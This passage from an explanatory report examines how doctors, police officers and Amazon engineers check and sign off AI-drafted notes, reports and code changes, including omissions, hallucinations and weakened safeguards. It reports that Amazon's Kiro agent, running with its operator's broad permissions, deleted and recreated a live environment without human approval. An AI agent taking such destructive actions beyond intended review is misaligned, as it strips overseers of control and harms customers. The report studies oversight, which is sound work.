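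Twenty hours of training evidently didn't protect these doctors. It may have helped a little, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without the chatbot, and because everyone had the same 75 minutes, it can't show whether more time would have narrowed the gap.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital that relies on senior staff to catch the software's mistakes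 would therefore still miss many.

A hard case can mislead a doctor and an AI in the same way, so agreement with a wrong AI isn't always automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 consultations with a simulated patient. The AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish whether seeing the suggestions misled anyone.

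The assistant also helped doctors reach the correct diagnosis. Those who saw its suggestions included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% for those who didn't, although their consultations took about 11% longer. The comparison group had no reference books or search engines, which probably exaggerates the assistant's benefit, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes it. Still, a doctor who follows some wrong advice can make fewer mistakes overall than a doctor with no advice. That is a good reason for a clinic to use such a tool, although fewer mistakes overall don't help the patient whose doctor accepted a wrong suggestion.

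### What AI scribes leave out

An AI scribe's draft is hard to check for a different reason. The doctor has to compare it with the consultation itself, and must rely on memory unless the product keeps a transcript or recording.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial AI scribes with scripts based on 11 real consultations. A researcher played the patient and a trainee doctor played the physician. Of the 44 draft notes, 31 (70%) contained at least one error, and 88 of the 127 errors were omissions. Biro and colleagues point out that a reader can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to remember the consultation to notice that something is missing. Remembering gets harder for doctors who see several more patients before they review the note.

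Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five digital scribes and compared the notes with a list of key details for each visit. On average the scribes missed or misreported 26% of the details, and about three quarters of the errors were omissions. The error rate ranged from 17% for the best product to 46% for the worst, which was free. Whoever chooses the product therefore strongly influences how many errors the doctor has to catch.

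Doctors at UC Davis Health in California reported fewer problems in real use. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 volunteers to rate some of the AI drafts of their own notes during a two-month pilot in 2024. Of the 356 drafts they rated, 18% left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained a hallucination. About 5% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

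These results may differ for several reasons. The products differed, and a research checklist may include details that a busy doctor wouldn't bother to write down. But the UC Davis doctors typically rated a draft almost four hours after the visit, and some had probably forgotten details the scribe had left out.

How much information a doctor needs beyond the note to catch an error depends on the error. The examples in the table come from Taylor and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, and *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, in which Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe their own scribe.

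| Error in the draft note | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| "Patient reports no fun" in place of nebivolol, a heart drug | Reading the note |
| The wrong dose of a medicine in the treatment plan | Comparing the note with the prescription |
| No mention of a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy | Remembering the visit, or going back to a recording |
| No mention that the patient hears badly, because the interpreter left it out | A recording, and somebody who speaks the patient's language |

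The interpreter's errors are the hardest to catch because the doctor never heard the correct version, and could check the note carefully from memory without finding anything wrong. In a simulation with 20 such errors, one AI scribe repeated 11 in its note and another repeated 12. When the interpreter had mistranslated the patient rather than the doctor, the two scribes together repeated 18 of 20 errors.

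The amount of editing is a poor guide to how well doctors check AI drafts. According to the scribe vendor's data on 960 notes at UC Davis, doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes unchanged. They may have read the unchanged notes and found nothing to correct, since they had no concerns about two thirds of the drafts they rated.

Ontario's government approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. The province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, reviewed tests of them on two simulated consultations and found that all 20 had problems with accuracy (Ars Technica, *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 2026). Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the tests were several years old and that scribes had improved since (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026).

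Spence also found that users didn't have to confirm that they had checked the notes, and recommended that the software require this. The minister responsible for procurement replied that doctors make the final decisions on matters such as prescribing, according to CP24 (2026). A confirmation button would record a sign-off, but a doctor could click it without reading the note. Spence took a more useful step as a patient when, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology, she asked her own doctor, who was using a scribe, to look at the transcript afterwards because she knew that scribes make mistakes.

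### Where the saved time goes

Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to reduce the hours doctors spend on notes, so careful checking takes back some of the time saved. *For the record* reviews these tools and cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

The largest study of time savings from AI scribes is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026. It compared changes in working time between 1,809 clinicians who had received a scribe and 6,772 who had not, at five American academic health systems. Scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, a fall of about 10%. Work outside normal hours did not change significantly.

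If a doctor sees 20 patients in those eight hours, the saving is 48 seconds per patient. An extra 48 seconds of checking per note would cancel out the saving. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved more than the average, at 27 minutes. Most of the clinicians chose to adopt the tool, so the saving might be smaller for reluctant users.

Randomised evidence also shows modest benefits. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to none. One product slightly reduced the time doctors spent on notes, but neither clearly reduced burnout. Several surveys without a comparison group found large falls in burnout, perhaps because doctors value looking at the patient instead of a keyboard, or because enthusiasts were more likely to reply.

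Rotenstein and colleagues also found that clinicians with a scribe completed about half a visit more per week, an increase of 1.7%, and frequent users completed one more. None of the five health systems made clinicians book extra patients in return for a scribe. Total time in the electronic record fell by less than documentation time did. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time reviewing notes for accuracy, answering messages or following up test results, but they did not measure which.

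So these employers had not filled the saved time with patients, at least in the first months, but they have an incentive to. The extra activity brought in an estimated $167 a month per clinician, so if a licence costs more than that, a hospital has to justify it in some other way or ask for more visits. Anderson and colleagues warn that licence costs could put explicit or implicit pressure on clinicians to see more patients. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a commentary on the study, which argues that health systems will waste the benefit if they just convert the time into visits, and that keeping staff and avoiding costly errors are also worth money. A doctor who saw two more patients a day with the same scribe would have more notes to check and less time for each.

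### What has helped clinicians check

Review can catch most errors under the right conditions. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Older speech recognition software types out what the doctor dictates, so many of its errors are wrong words that a reader can see. Some notes also go through a professional transcriptionist before the doctor signs them. But Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which significant errors got past both the transcriptionist and the doctor. They also report that estimates of how many signed dictated notes contain errors range from 4.8% to 71%.

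The UC Davis doctors found 19 draft notes with potentially serious errors, and they had some advantages over a doctor in a busy clinic. Taylor and colleagues asked them to assess only ten notes on each of two days and to look for four named problems, including omissions and hallucinations. Entering their answers took a median of 38 seconds per note. But nobody compared the notes with recordings to see what the doctors had missed, and most of the doctors rated fewer notes than they had agreed to, despite regular reminders.

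Having the source beside the draft also seems to help. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment, who saw each figure next to its source table, caught roughly 80% of simple copying errors. A scribe could similarly link each statement in the note to the moment in the recording that supports it. Hopkins, in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, proposes such links for public records. Hopkins also wants organisations to keep the original draft and log every substantial correction, so that managers can see how often staff fix the tool's mistakes.

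Links of this kind would help a doctor confirm what the note contains, but they would not reveal an allergy missing from the note, because there would be no sentence to link from. Keeping recordings also creates a privacy risk for patients, and Kuhn points out that recordings and drafts could become evidence in a lawsuit.

Preventing omissions is more promising than relying on clinicians to catch them. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record patients' medicines. It got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and only ten of those were omissions. Medication histories are an unusually easy case because they consist mostly of names, strengths and doses, which also makes gaps easier to notice than in a long account of symptoms. Kuhn advises doctors to say their findings aloud during the visit, since an audio-only scribe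 can't record what a doctor sees but doesn't mention. He also thinks that telling doctors to review the draft is incomplete unless they know which errors to expect.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which people deferred more to an AI's diagnostic advice when they saw its recommendation first. The effect appeared in doctors as well as laypeople, and was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first. Software could therefore ask for the doctor's own diagnosis before showing the AI's. This would take a little longer, but it would give the doctor an independent judgment to compare with the advice. In the patient-message simulation, a doctor who had to choose between "urgent" and "not urgent" before opening the draft might have noticed the child's symptoms.

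Adding an explanation to the AI's answer has a poorer record. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading AI answers hindered doctors, and showing them the AI's reasoning did not reduce the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. The explanation comes from the same system as the answer, so it is not an independent source. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its own cases were real ran into the same problem.

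### What simulations leave out

In most of these experiments, no patient could be harmed and no doctor could lose a licence. Doctors might check more carefully at work, where both are possible. They may also know the patient, which would make a false diagnosis of diabetes stand out, and a pharmacist or the patient may catch an error the doctor missed.

Other differences make errors harder to catch in real work. Doctors answer messages between appointments or at the end of a long day, and serious errors are rarer than in the experiments. In the experiments, four of the 18 draft replies were faulty, as were half of the cases given to one group in Pakistan, while the UC Davis doctors found potentially serious errors in about one note in 19. The checking formula predicts that doctors will check less when errors are rarer.

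If doctors missed two thirds of the serious errors in scribes' notes, as they did in the message simulation, about one signed note in 28 would contain one. A doctor with 20 patients a day would sign such a note roughly every day and a half. The true rate could be much lower, since doctors who have just seen a patient know more than participants reading an invented message. Anderson and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically evaluated how well proofreading works. A hospital that keeps recordings, with patients' consent, could do so by comparing a random sample of them with the signed notes, and could repeat the comparison after changing how many patients each doctor sees.

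## Police reports drafted by AI and signed by officers

A police officer who signs an AI-drafted report has much the same task as a doctor who signs an AI-written clinical note, because both have to compare the draft with an event they took part in. The officer's report can influence whether prosecutors charge someone with a crime. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2024) points out that police reports are often the only official account of an incident.

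### From body camera to signature

The best-known product is Draft One, which Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, announced in April 2024. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps for using it.

1. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft about five minutes later.
2. The officer selects the recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
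3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them.
4. A language model writes a first-person narrative, usually of 300 to 500 words, with marked blanks where it lacks information.
5. The officer edits the draft with the transcript alongside. An error message blocks any report that still contains a blank.
6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection and will testify to its accuracy if needed.

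Axon describes the blanks as a safeguard against hallucination, because it instructs the model to leave one wherever the report needs a missing detail, such as a suspect's height. That helps only if the model detects that the detail is missing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, gives the example of a person who says "yeah" to show that they are listening, which a draft could present as agreement or even a confession. Draft One also works from audio alone, so it can't determine whether a gesture was threatening.

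An officer could catch both errors by watching the video, but may not have access to it. When a department creates a new category of user, Axon's default setting lets those users draft reports from transcripts without viewing the footage. They can then check the draft only against their memory and the AI's transcript. Stanley argues that reading the draft can alter what the officer remembers, so memory is not a fully independent source either. He would prefer officers to dictate their own account and have software tidy it up. Draft One now offers something close to this, if the department allows drafts without a recording.

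### Squirrels and other tests of attention

Departments can set Draft One to insert absurd sentences in each draft. One of Axon's examples describes an international spy network of highly trained squirrels. Officers can't submit the report until they delete these sentences.

Few departments seem to want this. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying in 2024 that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." Nobody appears to have published a count since.

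The feature tests whether officers read the draft, not whether they check its accuracy. An officer who skims the text will notice the squirrels but may still miss a "yeah" that has been written up as a confession. The test would also catch an error like the one in an AI-written report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*. A plausible planted error, such as the wrong colour of car, would be a better test of whether they check it. Because the software inserts the error, it could still block a report that contains it, and the department could count how often each officer tried to submit one uncorrected.

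Another setting requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, from 10% to 40%, even if the draft is accurate. At 10%, an officer must change 40 words of a 400-word draft. Filling in blanks and moving words both count as changes, so an officer can meet the requirement by swapping two paragraphs.

Departments can switch off most of these safeguards. By default, Draft One does not write reports on felonies or arrests, but Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that most agencies using it at the time had applied it to all incidents. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes documents obtained by journalist Tekendra Parmar that show departments turning off the tools that identify AI-written reports. EFF also found that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

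A supervisor usually reads the report next. In a blind experiment, Adams and other criminologists asked 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for almost 22 years on average, to rate 80 reports. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of them, according to the ACLU, but the supervisors could not tell which. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, yet they approved about 22% of both kinds. Although the ratings measure perceived accuracy rather than actual errors, they suggest that a supervisor's review adds little protection against the AI's particular faults.

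### Who wrote which words

In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One did not keep the AI's draft after an officer pasted the narrative into the department's records and closed the window. Axon's logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what changed in between.

Some departments could not list their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida required officers to add a sentence disclosing the use of AI, and it found more than 3,000 such reports by searching for "Draft One".

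Suppose a report states that a man admitted taking a bicycle, but on the recording he only says "yeah" as the officer explains the complaint. The officer may have invented the confession, which is dishonest and could end a career, or carelessly missed the AI's misreading of the transcript. Without the AI's first draft, a dishonest officer can claim to have missed an AI error. In *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024), Smith says prosecutors had worried early on that an officer would testify, "The AI wrote that, I didn't."

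A careful officer who corrects four of the five errors in a draft looks just like a colleague who signed without reading, because the corrections leave no record. For the same reason, the department can't learn how often the AI makes mistakes.

Axon had discarded the drafts on purpose. One of its product managers said at a public discussion that the last thing the company wanted was to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors must give defendants any evidence that may help the defense, and an AI draft that contradicts the signed report might qualify. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said that officers remain fully responsible for the content and that departments have long kept only the final report.

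The comparison with ordinary drafts is weak because when an officer writes a report alone, every word in it is the officer's, whatever happened to earlier versions. With Draft One, as EFF points out, each sentence could have come from the officer or the AI. The worry about disclosure reflects the interests of Axon's customers more than those of a defendant.

Axon has since changed the product. Its guide describes an option, scheduled for December 2025, that stores the original draft to help departments comply with new laws. The option is off by default and does not save the officer's later edits, though anyone with the final report can compare it with the stored draft. The guide also describes a department-wide report on Draft One use, which EFF had been unable to find.

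### California's law and the prosecutors who refused

The main new law is California's SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025. According to a legal guide, *SB 524*, the law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers AI that drafts a narrative from body or vehicle camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must verify and sign it.

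The department must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by AI". The department also needs an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and, according to the California State Senate, the footage the report is based on. A California department that uses Draft One therefore has to turn on draft storage, which Axon leaves off by default.

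The law addresses part of Axon's concern about disclosure. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, only the official report counts as the officer's statement. A defence lawyer can use the first draft to show what the AI got wrong, but should not be able to present the AI's mistake as something the officer said.

Utah also passed a law in 2025, SB 180. According to EFF's review of that year, Utah requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports and makes officers certify that they have checked them for accuracy. EFF describes only California as requiring departments to keep the draft, and expected more states to pass laws in 2026.

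Some prosecutors have acted without waiting for a law. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative written with AI's help. The office said in its memo that it hoped such reports would become reliable in the near future. Such a refusal affects officers more directly than an acknowledgement does, because using AI saves them no time if prosecutors won't accept the report. In Michigan, the Wayne County prosecutor urged caution as more departments adopted the tools, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026).

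The San Diego Police Department prohibited AI-written reports earlier in 2026, but on 31 July it asked suppliers for information about a tool that would write them. The department wants faster reports so that officers can respond to calls more quickly. Mcwhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*, gives an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million.

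### The time officers were supposed to save

Axon has advertised Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut the time they spent writing reports by 82%. In October 2026 Axon still promised on its website to halve the time officers spend writing reports, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and timed 755 reports from opening to submission. Before the trial, reports took about 55 minutes on average.

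The researchers found no significant time saving. Their main estimate was that AI cut almost 30 minutes from each report, but a few reports that stayed open for a very long time made this estimate so imprecise that the true saving could easily have been zero. An analysis that gave those reports less weight put the saving at about 2%, with a margin of error from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. The trial may therefore have missed a small saving, but its results are very hard to reconcile with AI halving the time. When the researchers dropped the longest 5% of reports, the AI group took about three minutes longer, which was not significant either. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

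The study covered one department using a 2024 version of the software, but faster or better models would remove only some of the work. Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant and one of the researchers, told Proof News (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*) that officers probably spent time verifying and correcting drafts, and still had to enter data that the AI couldn't handle. Officers nevertheless felt more efficient, perhaps because the drafts left them less thinking to do.

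Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion after a three-month trial and decided not to keep Draft One. EFF reports that, according to the deputy chief, reviewing the drafts used up some of the time officers saved by generating them. In England, Hertfordshire police used a different tool to turn interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to Adams's summary for the ACLU, and The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports hallucinations and statements that were harder to read.

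In response to Proof News, Axon said Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes a report, or 40% of Manchester's average time per report. The company said its figures came from the experiences of many agencies. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, especially since officers in Manchester thought they were saving time when the measured times showed no saving.

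The promised saving can do harm even if it never materializes. Smith told investors that understaffed departments were moving money from hiring to technology. As with the British savings targets, a department that hires fewer officers because it counts on the saving leaves the officers it has with less time to check their reports. They still have to enter data and fill in the blanks, so comparing the draft with the recording is the easiest step to drop.

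### What the signature proves

| Question about a signed report | Signature alone | Signature and first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Did the officer adopt it as their own? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the officer correct the AI's errors? | No evidence either way | Any corrections are visible |
| Who introduced a false sentence? | Only the officer's word | Often clear from comparing the two versions |
| Did the officer check a draft that they left unchanged? | No evidence either way | Still unclear |

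As with the notes that doctors left unedited, somebody has to compare an unchanged draft with the footage to find out whether it needed correcting. The logs can help a little because they record when an officer requested the draft and when the officer signed it. An officer who signed two minutes after requesting a draft about a 40-minute incident can't have rewatched the full recording in between.

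Even if the AI's draft is stored, the officer misses the benefit of writing the report. The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson argues that having to justify a stop or search in writing reminds officers of the limits of their power. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, finds this argument compelling in theory but notes that much police writing was already boilerplate. An officer who used to paste in stock phrases loses less of this benefit by signing an AI's draft.

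The newer dictation feature also leaves a gap in the record. If an officer tells Draft One that the man admitted taking the bicycle, the software will include this in the first draft. Axon logs that the officer added something but does not keep the words, so the officer's claim will look like the AI's in the stored draft.

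## Software engineers at Amazon: usage targets, outages and sign-off

Software companies have long kept the kind of record that most police departments lack. Their systems store every version of a program and the names of the people who made and approved each change. Amazon should therefore have had good evidence about its outages in late 2025 and early 2026, but it still argued in public with the *Financial Times* over whether its AI tools or the engineers using them were at fault. At the time, the company was pressing those engineers to use AI more.

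### Targets and leaderboards

In July 2025 Amazon released Kiro, an AI agent that can write code and carry out other tasks. In November it steered its engineers towards Kiro and told them it did not plan to support additional coding tools from other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Tangermann, in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, reports that Amazon later gave in to their requests for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

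Amazon also set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week and tracked their use on internal leaderboards, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*. Some employees ran agents just to raise their count of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. One said the tracking had created "perverse incentives". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon closed an unofficial leaderboard called KiroRank in May 2026, after this practice raised concerns about wasted computing costs.

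Reports conflict on whether these figures affected performance reviews. In February, The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* reported that Amazon included AI use in staff evaluations. By May, the company had told employees that token counts would not affect their reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching (Fortune, 2026). They had some reason to worry, because Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers in October and January (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Fortune (2026) also reported in January that Amazon was asking employees to list their accomplishments for their reviews.

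Staff at companies other than Amazon also felt watched. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about inflating token use to avoid appearing to use too little AI. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues.

In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its engineers on how to measure their use of AI. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls token counts, adoption rates and numbers of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures because they are disconnected from what matters. He says engineers who find that AI doesn't help with a task should document why and tell their manager, and calls this "a finding, not a failing". But he also writes that the measures correlate well with useful output, and that engineers and managers may consider them, with care, when thinking about careers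 and performance. He suggests that managers look at the heaviest and lightest users on each team and ask whether the heaviest are producing more.

The memo gives engineers a better reason to turn down AI than the leaderboards did. But managers still have the usage counts, which don't include careful reviews that prevent outages. Engineers therefore have a reason to put their time into using AI rather than reviewing its output, as workers do when an employer can measure only one of two tasks.

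### What happened in December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, had an outage in mid-December that the *Financial Times* reported two months later. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Decoder, the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes an AWS employee as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention".

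Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI tools "entirely false".

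The two accounts of the December outage overlap more than the argument suggests. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which on AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Hart (2026) explains in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users decide what it may do.

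So the engineers had some control, since they could apparently have made the agent ask before each step. Whoever set up the role could also have given it narrower permissions, but Amazon did not say who that was, or whether the engineers running Kiro knew how much access it had. If they knew and let the agent work alone, they were careless, but if they reasonably believed that two colleagues would have to approve any deletion, they were relying on a safeguard that the company had told them to expect.

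Amazon argued that the same mistake could happen with any tool, or by hand. The permissions would have allowed it either way. But an engineer fixing a fault by hand would probably hesitate before deleting a live system, and would have time to notice that nobody had asked for a second approval. An agent with the same permissions can delete the system before anyone has considered whether it should, which is a good reason to give it fewer permissions than its operator has.

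Amazon also made peer review compulsory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, which went beyond telling users to be careful. If one person's mistake should never have been enough to take down a service, Amazon was responsible for the missing safeguard, whoever misconfigured the role. Blaming "user error" hides this and protects the reputation of a product that Amazon sells, much as blaming the pilot protected the aircraft's reputation in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone. On the known facts, though, the engineers are not scapegoats, because Amazon isn't known to have punished any of them.

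Blaming AI can also hide the cause of an outage. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, cites a much larger AWS disruption in October 2025, which began when two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the address of a database service. Amazon's published explanation involved no AI-written code. Hall argues that people who blame every outage on a language model will miss the specific faults that made each one possible.

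### Lost orders and a disputed approval rule

The problems spread to Amazon's shopping website in March 2026, when it had four serious incidents in a single week, according to Roytburg. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March an outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. These totals come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarises. According to the documents, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one cause of the 2 March incident, and the larger outage resulted from a change that somebody had released without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

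Amazon discussed the outages at a regular weekly meeting on 10 March. A document prepared for it listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions.

Amazon published another correction the next day, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this a user error, but gave a fuller explanation than it had in February, adding that its own systems had allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have".

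This error was harder to catch than an invented citation because the advice came from a real but outdated wiki page. A careful engineer who opened the page to check the advice could well have found the same advice there. To find the mistake, the engineer needed to know that the page was out of date or to test the change somewhere safe. Whoever was supposed to maintain the wiki had a better chance of preventing the error, and updating the page would have helped every engineer who used it.

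Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this, saying it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, from the sceptical newsletter Last Week in AWS, comments on how quickly Amazon was publishing corrections.

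Business Insider described a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that can directly affect shoppers. Two people had to review each change. Engineers also had to use an internal documentation and approval tool and an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called this "controlled friction".

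The denial is consistent with the reset, because the reset's rule covers every change to a critical system, whether or not an engineer used AI. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes, which depends on engineers admitting that they used AI. An engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention it. The 90 days would have ended in June, and Amazon does not appear to have published whether outages became less common.

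### What another signature costs

Extra approval takes the most time from senior engineers, who also design systems and deal with outages. In a hypothetical case, a senior engineer approves one change a day from each of six colleagues, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The reviews take two hours a day.

| Situation (invented figures) | Changes to approve each day | Minutes per review | Hours of review each day |
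|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| AI doubles the number of changes | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| The changes also take longer to understand | 12 | 30 | 6 |
| Only the quarter that affect critical systems need approval | 3 | 30 | 1.5 |

A senior engineer who still has only two hours for reviews can spend ten minutes on each of the 12 changes. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious bug, with or without AI, and a reviewer catches half of these bugs in 20 minutes but only 30% in ten. Before AI, the team submits 30 changes in a five-day week, and an average of 1.5 bugs get past the reviewer. With AI, it submits 60 changes, and an average of 4.2 bugs get past.

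Adding another hurried reviewer helps less than it seems to. Two people who each spend ten minutes and work independently would catch 51% of the bugs, about the same as one person who spends 20. They would catch fewer if each counted on the other, as the lawyers from two firms did in *Lacey*. The approach in the last row of the table is more promising because it reserves thorough reviews for the changes that could do the most damage. Amazon's reset was similar in that it covered only certain systems.

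Reviewers also can't catch errors in changes they never see. In December the agent's permissions apparently let it bypass the usual two-person approval, and the change behind the 5 March outage skipped the approval process. Making the existing review unavoidable would probably have helped more in both cases than requiring another signature.

### Evidence on workload

The broader evidence also suggests that AI can move work to reviewers. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, complained in September 2026 about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to sort out. Osmonbekov notes that Lütke had earlier made using AI a basic expectation of the job. The complaint shows that the problem exists at a company that strongly favours AI, but not how many hours colleagues spend on it.

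Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring employees. After workers adopted AI tools, the time they spent on email and messaging more than doubled, and their uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Reviewing someone else's code takes uninterrupted time, so this could make reviews worse. But people may adopt AI just as their workload is growing, which could also explain the changes, and ActivTrak benefits when employers worry about how their staff spend the day.

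Developers are more positive. In a 2025 survey by DORA, a Google research programme, more than 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Google sells AI coding tools, and people can misjudge their own productivity, as the police officers in Manchester did.

### Accountability anxiety

In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) looked more closely at how responsibility for AI output affects engineers. They interviewed 21 people at a 1,200-employee Danish company they call SoftHouse. The company makes software for public health, tax and government administration, where failures can have serious consequences. It had begun promoting AI a year earlier and asked staff to rate themselves on a five-level scale, from novice to someone who works through agents. Using AI was not compulsory, but several interviewees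 felt pressure to move up the scale.

All ten software engineers described what the researchers call accountability anxiety. They knew they would have to answer for the code but were not confident they understood it well enough to do so. One had to connect an app to parts of two phone systems that he did not know how to program. Claude could propose a solution, which took away the stress of the task, but he then wondered whether it worked and whether he could stand behind it. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said.

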